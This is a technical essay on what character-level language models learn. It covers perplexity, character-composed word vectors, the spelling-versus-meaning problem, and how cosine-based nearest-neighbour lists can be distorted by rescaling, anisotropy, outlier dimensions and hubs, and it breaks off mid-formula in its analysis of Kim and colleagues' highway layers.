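# Probing what character-level language models learn: nearest neighbours, spelling versus meaning, and the limits of the evidence

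## Character-level models and the question of form versus meaning

A character-level language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and takes letters, not whole words, as its input. Most of the studies that looked inside these models date from 2015 to 2019, when letter-based networks competed with networks that worked from a fixed list of words. Researchers used simple probes, which are methods for reading out what a model's internal representations encode. They checked which words the model represented most alike, plotted the representations as points on a plane, or trained a small classifier to predict a property of a word from its representation, such as whether it is a noun or a verb. The results looked partly like knowledge of meaning and partly like knowledge of spelling, and the main difficulty is telling the two apart.

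### Language models and perplexity

A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the words so far. After "the cat sat on the", a good model puts a lot of probability on *mat* or *floor* and next to none on *of*. Training adjusts the network's numerical parameters so that the words that came next in a large body of text receive more probability.

The usual score is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Kim, Jernite and colleagues (2016), in *Character-Aware Neural Language Models*, give the standard formula. For a test text of T words:

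PPL = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log Pr(word t | all earlier words) )

A model that gave every word of the test text a probability of 1/100 would have a perplexity of exactly 100, the same as choosing among a hundred equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better, but the comparison is only fair between models with the same vocabulary. Ling, Luís and colleagues (2015), in *Finding Function in Form*, point out that a model which groups its rare words into a single "unknown" outcome has fewer outcomes to choose between, so its perplexity can fall without it having learned the language any better.

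### Why words in similar contexts get similar vectors

A network does arithmetic, so it needs each word as a list of numbers, called a word vector. The simplest kind is a row of counts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count the words that appear within four words of each occurrence of a given word in Wikipedia. Near *cherry* they find *pie* 442 times, *sugar* 25 times and *computer* twice. Near *strawberry* the same three counts are 60, 19 and 0. For *digital* and *information*, *computer* appears 1,670 and 3,325 times and *pie* only 5 times each, so the counts alone separate the fruit words from the computing words.

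The idea behind this goes back to linguists of the 1950s and carries the name distributional hypothesis: words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with *ongchoi*. A reader who has met the word only beside garlic, rice and salty leaves, and who has met *spinach* and *chard* in the same company, will guess that ongchoi is a leafy green. (It is water spinach.)

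Neural networks learn shorter vectors, typically of fifty to a few hundred numbers, instead of storing counts. *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) describes how one popular method, skip-gram, does this. Every word w has a vector v_w, and every context c (in the basic version, a nearby word) has a vector v_c. The model estimates the probability that a pair really occurred in the text as 1/(1 + e^(−v_w·v_c)), where the dot product v_w·v_c is large when the two vectors point the same way. Training raises this probability for pairs from the text and lowers it for random pairs. Because *spinach* and *chard* both occur near *garlic* and *leaves*, their vectors move towards the same context vectors and so end up near each other. This explanation is intuitive, and Levy and Goldberg had found no formal proof that skip-gram behaves this way. A language model learns its vectors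 by predicting the next word, but the effect is much the same. If the same words tend to follow *cherry* and *strawberry*, similar vectors for the two will help the model predict those words.

### A table of words, or a network that reads letters

Until the mid-2010s, models normally stored word vectors in a lookup table with one column for each word in the vocabulary. Training can change each column independently, which Ling and colleagues argue is the basic flaw. A model with a lookup table may well learn that *cats* is to *cat* as *kings* is to *king*, but nothing in it represents the added *s* as evidence for that relationship.

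Looking up word vectors in a table works worst for rare words. Kim and colleagues give the example of *eventful*, *eventfully*, *uneventful* and *uneventfully*, which should have related vectors. With a table, the model has to learn each word's vector separately, from the few times that word occurs.

New words are a bigger problem, and they keep appearing as a text grows. Jurafsky and Martin describe vocabulary growth with Herdan's law, |V| = kN^β, where N is the length of the text in words, |V| is the number of distinct words in it, and β often falls between 0.44 and 0.56. At β = 0.5, doubling the text adds about 40% more distinct words. So any finite table will lack some words, which are called out-of-vocabulary words because they are absent from the model's training word list. Ling and colleagues give the example of *Frenchification*, which has no column in the table even if the training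 text contained both *French* and *-ification*. The usual remedy was to replace every such word with one generic "unknown" marker, which gives *Frenchification* the same vector as a misspelling like *looooook*.

Word-embedding tables can also be very large. Ling and colleagues counted about 20 million distinct word forms in English Wikipedia, so a table storing fifty numbers for each form would need a billion parameters.

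The alternative is a character-composed word vector, which a network computes from the word's letters. In Ling and colleagues' version, a very small table holds one vector per character. An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence item by item and keeps a memory of what it has read, reads the letters from left to right, and a second LSTM reads them from right to left. The word's vector is a weighted sum of their final states. It has the same length as a column of the old table, so this method can replace the table in any network. Because the LSTMs read the letters in order, they can give *dog* and *god* different vectors, whereas adding up the letter vectors would give both words the same one. Kim and colleagues instead used a convolutional network, in which each of several hundred filters scores short runs of letters and keeps only its highest score within the word. A highway layer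 then mixes those scores.

Letter-based models predicted text better than word-based ones. For English, Ling and colleagues replaced a word table of 4.3 million parameters with a letter-based network of about 180,000, and perplexity fell from 59.4 to 57.4. In Turkish, which expresses much of its grammar through suffixes, it fell from 44.0 to 32.9. Kim and colleagues compared models of nearly equal size on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of about a million words of English, and found a perplexity of 78.9 for letters against 85.4 for words. Part of this advantage comes from scarce training data, though. On German text with a 10,000-word vocabulary, their letter-based model cut perplexity by 17% when trained on one million words and by 9% when trained on 25 million. It also trained at about half the speed of the word-based model on the Penn Treebank.

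### Four ways to feed text to a model

The word "character-level" covers designs that differ in what they read and what they predict. Here is what each would receive for the word *cafés*:

| Kind of model | Input for *cafés* | Usual prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Model with character-composed word vectors | c, a, f, é, s, which a network merges into one vector for the word | the next word |
| Wordless model | c, a, f, é, s and then a space, as separate steps in one long stream | the next character |
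| Byte-level model | 99, 97, 102, 195, 169, 115 (the *é* takes two bytes) | the next byte |
| Subword model | chunks such as *caf* and *és*, each as an index number in a fixed list | the next chunk |

Kim's and Ling's models read characters but predict words, choosing each next word from a closed list. This matters for the probes because the models' word vectors are shaped entirely by training to predict words. A model that both reads and predicts characters has no word list. It can produce new words letter by letter, but it has no ready-made word vectors, so a researcher has to decide which of its internal states to treat as the vector for a word. Such models existed by 2011, and Kim and colleagues note that word-based models generally outperformed them.

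Modern language models read text as subword chunks by default (*Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, 2026). These chunks keep the vocabulary finite and can still be combined into new words, but the model receives only their index numbers, not the letters inside them. Efficiency explains much of the success of subword models. Byte-level models must process far longer sequences, so they need more compute to train and generate text more slowly (*Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models*, 2026).

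Byte-level models are still an active line of research in 2026, for reasons that researchers in 2015 would have recognized. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) argues that an alphabet of 256 symbols covers any text with no unknown words and keeps the spelling visible. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) adds support for the old argument about misspellings. In its experiments, a byte-level model held up better than token-based ones under typos and changes of case.

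### Spelling is weak evidence of meaning

A network that builds vectors from letters starts with a handicap. Words with similar spellings give it similar inputs, and similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs unless training forces them apart. Yet similar spelling, as Ling and colleagues stress, is neither necessary nor sufficient for similar function. Their examples are *butter* and *batter*, which look alike and mean different things, and *rich* and *affluent*, which mean nearly the same and look nothing alike. Two more pairs complete a grid:

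| | Similar meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar spelling** | cat / cats | butter / batter |
| **Different spelling** | rich / affluent | hole / agreement |

Edit distance measures how differently two words are spelled by counting the fewest single-letter insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one into the other. *Butter* is one step from *batter*, and *cat* is one step from *cats*. *Rich* and *affluent*, which share no letters, are eight steps apart. To measure similarity in meaning, researchers use human ratings or dictionary resources. In SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people rated for similarity from 0 to 10, *vanish* and *disappear* score 9.8, and *hole* and *agreement* score 0.3.

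Word pairs that are similar in spelling but not meaning, such as *butter/batter*, or the reverse, such as *rich/affluent*, help show whether a network groups words by spelling or by meaning. *Cat* and *cats* are of little use for this because grouping by either would put them together.

When spelling carries meaning, it is mostly through morphemes, the smallest units of a word that carry meaning or grammar. *Fox* has one morpheme, *cats* has two (*cat* and the plural *-s*), and *carefully* has three (*care*, *-ful* and *-ly*). A character-level model isn't given morpheme boundaries, so it has to learn from the training text that *-s* marks the plural in *cats* but not in *bus*.

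Pimentel, McCarthy and colleagues (2019), in *Meaning to Form*, used language models to estimate how much a word's form and meaning reveal about each other once morphemes are excluded. They trained one network to predict words sound by sound, and another to do the same after receiving a vector for the word's meaning. They chose meaning vectors that contain no spelling information, to keep the test from being circular. The second network's improvement over the first measures how much meaning reveals about form. For English words of a single morpheme, knowing the meaning removed 0.11 of the 3.40 bits of uncertainty per sound, or 3.2%. The figures for Dutch and German were 4.8% and 5.3%. Some of the reduction comes from clusters such as *gleam*, *glow* and *glisten*.

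Dautriche, Mahowald and colleagues (2016), in *Wordform Similarity Increases With Semantic Similarity*, studied the same relationship using edit distance. They took the 5,000 most frequent words of Wikipedia in each of 100 languages, compared words of equal length, and correlated edit distance with distance in meaning. Among four-letter words the correlation was positive in all 100 languages, and in 94 it was stronger than chance, which they estimated by shuffling the meanings 10,000 times. But the correlation averaged only 0.04, which corresponds to less than 0.2% of the variance.

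Both studies tried to exclude morphology, so their numbers understate how much information letters carry in ordinary text, which is full of affixes such as *-ed*, *-ing* and *un-*. But those affixes mostly indicate grammar.

### Grammatical similarity

Two words are grammatically similar if they share a part of speech or an inflection, whether or not their meanings are close. The grid omits this kind of similarity, which can be mistaken for similarity in meaning. Pimentel and colleagues ran into this problem when they extended their study to about a thousand basic words in each of 106 languages. Meaning appeared to explain 1.37% of the uncertainty about a word's form, but the figure dropped to 0.2% when they controlled for word class (noun, verb and so on). Both figures are probably too low, because the word lists were short and the study used English vectors to represent meanings in every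 language. Still, most of the apparent link between form and meaning was a link between form and word class.

The same confusion affects even word vectors trained without access to letters. Levy and Goldberg trained two sets of lookup-table vectors, one using nearby words as contexts and the other using grammatical relations from an automatic parser. With a window of five words on each side, the nearest neighbours of *dancing* (the words with the most similar vectors) were *singing*, *dance*, *dances*, *dancers* and *tap-dancing*. With grammatical contexts they were *singing*, *rapping*, *breakdancing*, *miming* and *busking*, all *-ing* forms. The nearest neighbours of *Turing* with grammatical contexts were *Pauling*, *Hotelling*, *Heting*, *Lessing* and *Hamming*. Levy and Goldberg suspect that the part-of-speech tagger occasionally mistook these surnames for verb forms. If so, spelling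 affected the vectors through the tagger.

Opposites also turn up as nearest neighbours, because they fit the same slots in a sentence. *The Linguistic Structure of Dependency-Conditioned Embeddings* (2026) compares four kinds of vectors, and in all four the closest neighbour of *heavy*, in the sense of weight, is *light*. The two words share a subject and a part of speech, but whether that makes them "semantically similar" depends on who is judging. Words can also be related without being alike, as Jurafsky and Martin point out with *coffee* and *cup*. In Levy and Goldberg's window-based vectors, *Florida* is near its own cities, while in their vectors based on grammatical relations it is near other states.

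In Ling and colleagues' character-level model, one of the nearest neighbours of *increased* is *decreased*. The two words are two edits apart, share a past-tense ending and relate to the same subject, but they have opposite meanings. Their closeness could be evidence that the model has learned about spelling, grammar or meaning, and the neighbour list alone does not show which.

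## How a nearest-neighbour list is computed, and what cosine similarity can hide

The list that put *decreased* near *increased* comes from a short procedure, which a researcher can run for any query word on almost any network:

1. Choose the layer whose numbers will serve as word vectors.
2. Choose the candidate vocabulary, the set of words allowed to appear in the list.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the query's vector and each candidate's vector.
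4. Sort the candidates from highest score to lowest and drop the query word itself.
5. Print the top five or ten.

Choosing the layer is easy when a model has a lookup table, which stores one vector per word. In Kim and colleagues' letter-based model, the vector can be taken from at least two places, before and after the highway layer. Higher layers mix in the earlier words of the sentence, so a word has a different vector each time it occurs, and the researcher has to pick one sentence or average over many sentences. In a model with no word units, the researcher might use the state after the word's last letter.

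The candidate vocabulary matters more for character-level models than for others. A letter-based network, unlike a lookup table, can compute a vector for any string, so the candidates could be the 10,000 most common words or every word form in English Wikipedia, typos included. If the network relies on spelling, strings like *Increased* and *increasd* would probably fill the top of the list for *increased* and keep *decreased* off it. Without those strings, the same vectors would give a list that looks much more like knowledge of English. A frequency cut-off also changes the list by removing rare words.

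Published tables tend to give the query words, their neighbours and the name of the similarity measure. They often leave out the candidate vocabulary, the treatment of capitals and inflected forms, any adjustment of the vectors before the comparison, and how the researchers picked the query words. Reporting more of this takes little space. In *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) compare word vectors inside two large language models. They explain that they use only those of the 50,688 vocabulary items that exactly match a whole word in their annotated datasets, and they name and justify their distance measure.

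### The formula, and an example that flips

For two vectors u and v, cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² × √Σvᵢ²)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Doubling the length of either vector does not change the similarity.

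Rescaling one coordinate can change which word is nearest by cosine similarity. Suppose the query is (1, 1), word A is (1, 0.2) and word B is (0.1, 1). For A, the dot product is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.2, and the lengths are √2 ≈ 1.41 and √1.04 ≈ 1.02, so the cosine is 1.2 / 1.44 ≈ 0.83. The same calculation for B gives 0.77, so A is the nearest neighbour. If the second coordinate of all three vectors is multiplied by 3, the cosine falls to 0.76 for A and rises to 0.96 for B, so B becomes the nearest neighbour.

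| | Query | Word A | Word B | Cosine with A | Cosine with B | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (1, 0.2) | (0.1, 1) | 0.83 | 0.77 | A |
| Second coordinate × 3 | (1, 3) | (1, 0.6) | (0.1, 3) | 0.76 | 0.96 | B |

The order flips because stretching one axis changes the angles between the vectors. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) proves that rotating all the vectors together, or enlarging every coordinate by the same factor, leaves each cosine unchanged.

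### Same predictions, different neighbours

This matters because training often doesn't fix the size of each coordinate. A network uses a word vector by multiplying it by the weights of the next layer. Suppose one unit in that layer has the weights 2 and 3. In the original version, the query gives it 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 5, word A gives 2.6 and word B gives 3.2. In the stretched version, dividing the second weight by 3 makes the weights 2 and 1. The query then gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, and A and B again give 2.6 and 3.2. The rest of the network's computation and its perplexity are the same in both versions, but the query has a different nearest neighbour.

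In general, let x_w be the column of the lookup table for word w, let W be the weight matrix of the next layer and let D be any invertible matrix. (A diagonal D stretches each coordinate separately, as in the example.) Replace every x_w by D x_w and W by W D⁻¹. Then

(W D⁻¹)(D x_w) = W x_w

and the predictions stay the same. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, gives this argument for any hidden layer followed by a linear one. It covers language models in which an LSTM reads the word vectors, because an LSTM uses its input only by multiplying it by weight matrices, and each of those can take a factor of D⁻¹.

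Building the vectors from letters doesn't avoid this problem if the last step is linear. Ling and colleagues compute the vector for word w as a weighted sum of two LSTM states, x_w = F f_w + B b_w + c, where f_w and b_w are the states, F and B are weight matrices and c is a constant vector. Replacing F, B and c with DF, DB and Dc makes the network produce D x_w for every word, including words it has never seen. Because all words share one network, training can no longer move one word independently of the others, but it can still stretch them all at once, which is enough for the argument.

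Kim and colleagues' model is harder to stretch, because its last step before the word-level network is a highway layer. For each coordinate, such a layer computes

output = t × (new value) + (1 − t) × (input)

where t is a gate between 0 and 1. The new value comes from a weight matrix, which can absorb a stretch. The input term has no weights of its own. To make that output coordinate three times larger, the input would have to be three times larger too, and in Kim's model the input is a filter's highest score, which a squashing function keeps between −1 and 1. So the exact trick fails unless the gate stays fully open at t = 1. Cain mentions residual pathways, which also pass input along unchanged, as something that may narrow the choice of coordinates in practice, but the experiments don't include any. And a limit on stretching only means that the predictions do more to fix the scale of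 each coordinate. It doesn't make that scale the right one for measuring similarity.

### When the cosines are arbitrary

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) gives the best-known version of the argument, using recommender systems. The models it studies learn a vector for each user and each item, such as a film, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two vectors. With contexts in place of users and words in place of items, this is very close to skip-gram, in which the probability of a pair depends only on v_w · v_c.

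The predictions depend on a matrix product A Bᵀ, where the rows of B are the item vectors. Replacing A by AD and B by BD⁻¹, with D diagonal, leaves this product unchanged because D and D⁻¹ cancel. But it can change the similarity of two items, which is calculated by comparing rows of B with each other. That calculation then contains B D⁻² Bᵀ, where D doesn't cancel. A neighbour list has the same structure, since it compares words with each other, while training compares words only with contexts.

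Whether training leaves D undetermined depends on the regulariser, the penalty that discourages large weights. Steck and colleagues solved two cases exactly. If the penalty applies to the product A Bᵀ, every D gives an equally good solution. In a model with as many dimensions as items, one such D gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0. If the penalty applies to the two matrices separately, as weight decay does, the solution is unique up to rotation, so the cosines are unique. Both cases arise in practice, because in linear models the first penalty is equivalent to dropout, which randomly deletes inputs during training.

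Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, and the item similarities looked very different under three reasonable choices of D. The cosines are arbitrary in the sense that many sets of them fit the same predictions. A printed list still isn't random, because training settles on one scaling through its starting values, optimiser and regulariser, but these may have little to do with meaning. Even for the unique solution, they leave open whether its cosines are the best guide to semantic similarity. Their proofs cover only linear models, though they expect deep networks to be as bad or worse, because different layers often have different regularisers.

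*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the algebra but attributes the problem to how the vectors are trained. If training forces every word vector to have length 1, the vectors can't be stretched unevenly, because with thousands of words practically any uneven stretch would change the length of some vector. Many modern sentence-embedding systems train this way. On such vectors, cosine and straight-line (Euclidean) distance also give identical neighbour lists, since the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos(u, v). Rescaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because cosine similarity already does that. This argument seems right to me, but it doesn't cover the older character-level work, because Kim's and Ling's models had no such constraint.

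Cain inserted a D and its inverse into trained image classifiers and compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after. The predictions agreed on every image, but the two sets of neighbours had a Jaccard overlap (shared items divided by all distinct items) of 0.72, both for a small network on handwritten digits and for a convolutional one on photographs. Two lists of ten with that overlap share about 8.4 items, so about 16% of the neighbours changed, not 28% as Cain reads it. With a D that stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, the overlap fell to 0.63 and the single nearest neighbour changed for 37% of images. The experiment used images rather than words, and Cain chose the stretches rather than observing ones that occur naturally. Still, the top of a short neighbour list, which is the part that papers print, is clearly fragile.

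One fix is whitening, which rescales the vectors so that their spread is the same in every direction. Two copies of a model whose vectors have been stretched differently then give the same nearest-neighbour list. But whitening may also amplify directions that contain only noise.

### A direction that every word shares

Stretching would be a problem even if word vectors were spread evenly across all directions, but real ones tend to point roughly the same way, a property called anisotropy. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, examined six sets of lookup-table vectors and found that the average vector in each set was far from zero, with a length between a sixth and a half of a typical word vector's. In the widely used word2vec vectors trained on Google News text, the average vector has length 0.69 and a typical word vector has length 2.04.

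A shared component raises all the cosines, but it can also reorder them. For a query at (1, 0), a word A at (2, 1) and a word B at (0.1, 0.1), the cosines with the query are 0.89 for A and 0.71 for B. If all three vectors gain a third coordinate of 3, the cosines become 0.93 and 0.96. B now ranks above A because its first two coordinates are so small that it points almost exactly along the shared direction, and the other words are fairly close to that direction too.

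The remedy is centring, which means subtracting the vocabulary's average vector from every word's vector. Mu and Viswanath also remove the few directions along which the centred vectors vary most, roughly one for every hundred dimensions. They scored the vectors by how well the cosines matched human similarity ratings, using a rank correlation multiplied by 100. On SimLex-999, the score rose from 44.2 to 45.1 for word2vec and from 40.8 to 45.0 for GloVe, another standard set of vectors. The average gain across seven datasets was a modest 2.3%, and GloVe's score fell on one of them, from 77.0 to 74.4. The average vector depends on which words are included, so the choice of vocabulary also affects the cosines after centring.

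Anisotropy also makes a cosine score hard to interpret. Luisto (2025), in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, computed the cosine of every pair of input vectors in several subword models. The mean was 0.44 in one version of BERT, 0.27 in GPT-2 and 0.02 in one version of RoBERTa. A score of 0.5 is therefore about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean in that BERT, but almost nine above it in that RoBERTa. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, found the same split across dozens of open models, with some averages close to zero and others anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, found the problem in sentence embeddings too, where a fixed threshold can keep most pairs with one model and few with another. A neighbour's score of 0.78 therefore means very little unless the paper also gives the typical score for a random pair.

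### A few oversized dimensions

Sometimes one or two coordinates account for most of the cosine similarity. The cosine is a sum in which coordinate i contributes uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In two late layers of XLNet, a language model with 768 dimensions, a single coordinate contributed at least 99% of the average cosine. In the final layer, that coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others had a mean near 0 and a standard deviation below 1. In the older lookup-table vectors, the largest coordinate contributed 3% for word2vec and 10.5% for GloVe.

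Timkey and van Schijndel then deleted the largest coordinate and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. The new cosines explained 99.8% of the variance for word2vec but 2.8% for the last layer of XLNet, so pairs that had looked similar in XLNet no longer did. Yet when they switched off individual coordinates inside the working models, the ones that dominated the cosine were not the ones that mattered most for predictions.

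The problem appeared in the late layers of BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet. In their input layers, deleting the largest coordinate changed almost nothing (99.9% of the variance remained). Character-composed word vectors also sit at the input end of a network, like the vectors in a lookup table, so they may avoid the problem. The experiment didn't test this, because none of its models built word vectors from letters as Kim's and Ling's do. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This takes little compute, and they report that cosines then track human judgements more closely.

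### Hubs

A hub is a word that appears in many other words' neighbour lists. Counting how many lists of length k each word appears in helps find hubs. The average count is k, so with lists of ten, a word that appears in several hundred is suspicious.

Hubs are partly a product of high-dimensional geometry. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) illustrates this with random points in 300 dimensions, where none of 10,000 distances is below 20 and most are around 25. When all points are almost equally far apart, a point slightly closer to the centre of the cloud becomes the nearest neighbour of many others without resembling them.

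Using cosine should reduce the problem. In simulations by Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, the skewness of the counts, which is near 0 when no point is a hub, was 11.6 for random high-dimensional vectors. It fell to 0.4 after they scaled the vectors to length 1, which makes Euclidean distance rank neighbours exactly as cosine does. But the same scaling did not always work on real models. Nielsen and colleagues compared the vectors that each of five large language models stores for the items in its vocabulary. By Euclidean distance, all five had strong hubs, mostly junk such as line breaks with dozens of spaces in Pythia, a placeholder called *madeupword0000* in OPT, and fragments like *remn* and *glimp* in OLMo. Scaling the vectors to length 1 removed the problem only in OLMo.

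Restricting the candidates to whole English words would hide most of this junk, which is a good reason to do it and to report having done it. When these models predict text, they compare a context with each possible next item, rather than comparing vocabulary items with each other. Nielsen and colleagues found hubs in that comparison too, but those were common words and punctuation marks such as *the* and the comma, which are often sensible guesses. On one dataset, Pythia was right 39% of the time when it predicted a hub and 28% when it didn't.

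Some hubs in a vocabulary are meaningful. Guha counted tokens that were the single nearest neighbour of many others, often ten or more, and most were at the centre of a group of spelling variants such as *cat*, *Cat* and *cats*. These were subword models, which don't receive letters, so the variants must have come together through the way people use them. In a character-level model the same cluster could come from use, spelling or both.

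### Frequent words

Cosine similarity can also underestimate how similar frequent words are. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Ai, 2026) cites 2022 work by Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, who found that this happens systematically in models whose word vectors depend on context. They attributed it to the greater length of frequent words' vectors, since cosine divides by vector length. In a neighbour list, this would push common words down and rarer ones up.

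Lookup-table vectors also carry frequency information. Mu and Viswanath found that the two directions along which the vectors vary most are closely related to how often a word occurs. Two words can score as similar partly because both are common or both are rare, and removing those two directions reduces this effect. It is less clear whether character-composed vectors behave the same way. A network that computes *eventful* and *uneventfully* from shared letters and weights has less room to store how often each word occurs, but the letters give clues, since common words tend to be short.

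### Measures based on rank

If a few very large coordinates distort the cosine similarity, one option is a rank-based measure, which replaces each coordinate with its rank within its vector and then correlates the two sets of ranks. A coordinate of 180 among values near 0 then gets the highest rank, and how far it exceeds the others has no effect.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026), the most thorough recent test, compares 19 similarity measures on 19 models and 7 datasets of sentence pairs. Cosine's disadvantage depended on how the vectors were spread. In ten models, the variance was spread over many coordinates, and the best alternative beat cosine by only 0.001 in rank correlation with the human labels. In the other nine, a few directions held much of the variance, and the rank-based measure beat cosine by 0.053 on average, against a cosine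 score of 0.324. In GPT-2, the extreme case, one coordinate held 41% of the variance, and two random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996, which leaves very little room for similar sentences to score higher.

Parupudi also tested the cause by deleting the ten strongest directions from the nine crowded models. This raised cosine's score from 0.324 to 0.417 and removed 87% of the other measures' advantage over it, while deleting ten random directions removed only 10%. On the well-spread models, deleting the strongest directions lowered cosine's score slightly, by 0.014, because those directions held useful information. It is therefore worth checking a model before applying Mu and Viswanath's repair. The share of variance held by the largest coordinate predicts quite well whether cosine performs poorly, and it takes one line of code to compute.

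Ai proposes a different order-based measure, *recos*, which divides the dot product by the largest value it could reach if the coordinates of each vector could be freely reordered. Two vectors with a positive dot product therefore get a perfect score whenever their coordinates rise and fall in the same order, even if the vectors are not proportional. *Recos* beat cosine in 71 of 77 combinations of model and dataset, but by an average of 0.29 points out of 100, which is negligible for most purposes. For word2vec the gain was 0.02.

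Both studies compared whole sentences, so they provide little direct evidence about lists of single words. The argument of Steck and colleagues also applies to rank-based measures. Multiplying the second coordinate of (1, 0.2) by 6 gives (1, 1.2), which reverses the order of the coordinates and so changes a rank-based measure.

### Does the choice of measure matter in practice?

The choice of distance measure does not always change the results. Papadimitriou and Prince used rank correlation as their main measure because of the oversized dimensions that Timkey and van Schijndel had found. When they repeated their experiments on meaning with cosine and Euclidean distance, they got "nearly identical outcomes". Those experiments followed the vocabulary vectors of two models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, through training, and checked at each stage how well the distances between words matched human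 ratings and the distances between GloVe vectors.

This is good evidence that cosine's distortions need not ruin a study. It fits the other results because the vectors came from the input and output ends of the models, not from the late hidden layers where one coordinate can dominate. It is weaker evidence about neighbour lists, for two reasons. First, the experiments correlate distances over hundreds of word pairs, so a few swapped pairs make no visible difference, whereas a list of five words can change completely if a few candidates with almost equal scores swap ranks. Second, all three measures use the same coordinates. If training had stretched those coordinates differently, all three measures would have changed and could still have agreed with each other.

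## Neighbours before and after the highway layer: the 2015 character-aware model

The claim that a letter-based network learns meaning as well as spelling rests partly on one small table. Kim and colleagues, who posted their model in 2015 and published it in 2016, list the nearest neighbours of eight words at two points in the network. Before the highway layers, the neighbours of *you* are *your*, *young*, *four* and *youth*, and after them the nearest neighbour is *we*. The natural interpretation is that the highway layers add meaning, but whether that is right depends on what each layer can do with a word.

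### From letters to the next word

The network adds a start marker and an end marker to the word, then looks up a vector of 15 numbers for each character and marker. The five-letter word *while* becomes a grid of 15 rows and 7 columns.

A filter is a smaller grid of weights, 15 rows by w columns, that slides along the word and gives a score to every run of w characters:

f[i] = tanh( ⟨C[i … i+w−1], H⟩ + b )

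Here C is the word's grid, H is the filter and b is a constant. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, and tanh maps the result to between −1 and 1. A filter of width 3 has five positions in *while*. Kim and colleagues' larger model has 1,100 filters: 50 of width 1, 100 of width 2, 150 of width 3, and 200 of each width from 4 to 7.

Max-over-time pooling then keeps only each filter's highest score:

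y = max over i of f[i]

Every word, whatever its length, is now represented by a list of 1,100 numbers. Each number measures how strongly one filter matched its best-fitting run of letters in the word, but not where that run occurred.

The pooled vector y goes into a highway layer, which computes

t = σ(W_T y + b_T)

z = t ⊙ g(W_H y + b_H) + (1 − t) ⊙ y

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, σ maps numbers to between 0 and 1, and g replaces negative numbers with 0. The transform gate t weights the new value, and the carry gate, 1 − t, weights the old one. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015) introduced these layers in *Training Very Deep Networks* to make networks with dozens of layers trainable, and advised starting b_T at a negative value so that each layer begins by mostly copying its input. Kim and colleagues start it near −2. Since σ(−2) is about 0.12, a new layer passes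 on about 88% of each value. The large model has two stacked highway layers, so before training the vectors on either side of them should have much the same neighbours, and any big difference in the published table comes from training.

The result z takes the place of the lookup-table vector and goes into a two-layer LSTM with 650 units per layer, which combines it with a running summary of the earlier words. From the LSTM's output h, the model computes the probability of each word j in the vocabulary:

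Pr(next word = j) = exp(h · p_j + q_j) / Σ_k exp(h · p_k + q_k)

Each word has its own output vector p_j and constant q_j, so the model still has a lookup table for the words it predicts. The design was still in use in 2025, when *Language Modelling for Speaker Diarization in Telephonic Interviews* described a language model that takes its word vectors from the same kind of convolutional and highway layers.

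Training adjusts everything below the LSTM only to predict the next word, so it tends to give similar vectors to words with similar continuations, whether or not their meanings are close.

### Why pooling favours spelling

Words that share runs of letters trigger the same filters. Take *his* and *this*, with ‹ for the start marker and › for the end marker:

| Width | Runs in *his* | Also in *this* | Also in *their* |
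|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ‹, h, i, s, › | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 2 | ‹h, hi, is, s› | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 3 | ‹hi, his, is› | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | ‹his, his› | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| 5 | ‹his› | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

If a filter's highest-scoring run of characters in *his* also occurs in *this*, its output for *this* is at least as high. The two outputs are equal unless an extra run in *this*, such as *th*, scores higher, so many entries of the two pooled vectors will be identical. *Their* has the same grammatical role as *his*, but the two words share no run of two or more characters.

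Runs of characters don't have to match exactly. A filter's score before tanh is a sum with one term per character, so ‹hi and ‹hh share two of their three terms. This helps explain why *hhs*, the abbreviation of the US health department, is a neighbour of *his*.

A filter of width 5 covers a three-letter word completely, markers included, so it might seem able to learn a group of related words. But because the score is a sum over positions, every filter of that width satisfies

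score(*big*) + score(*fat*) = score(*fig*) + score(*bat*)

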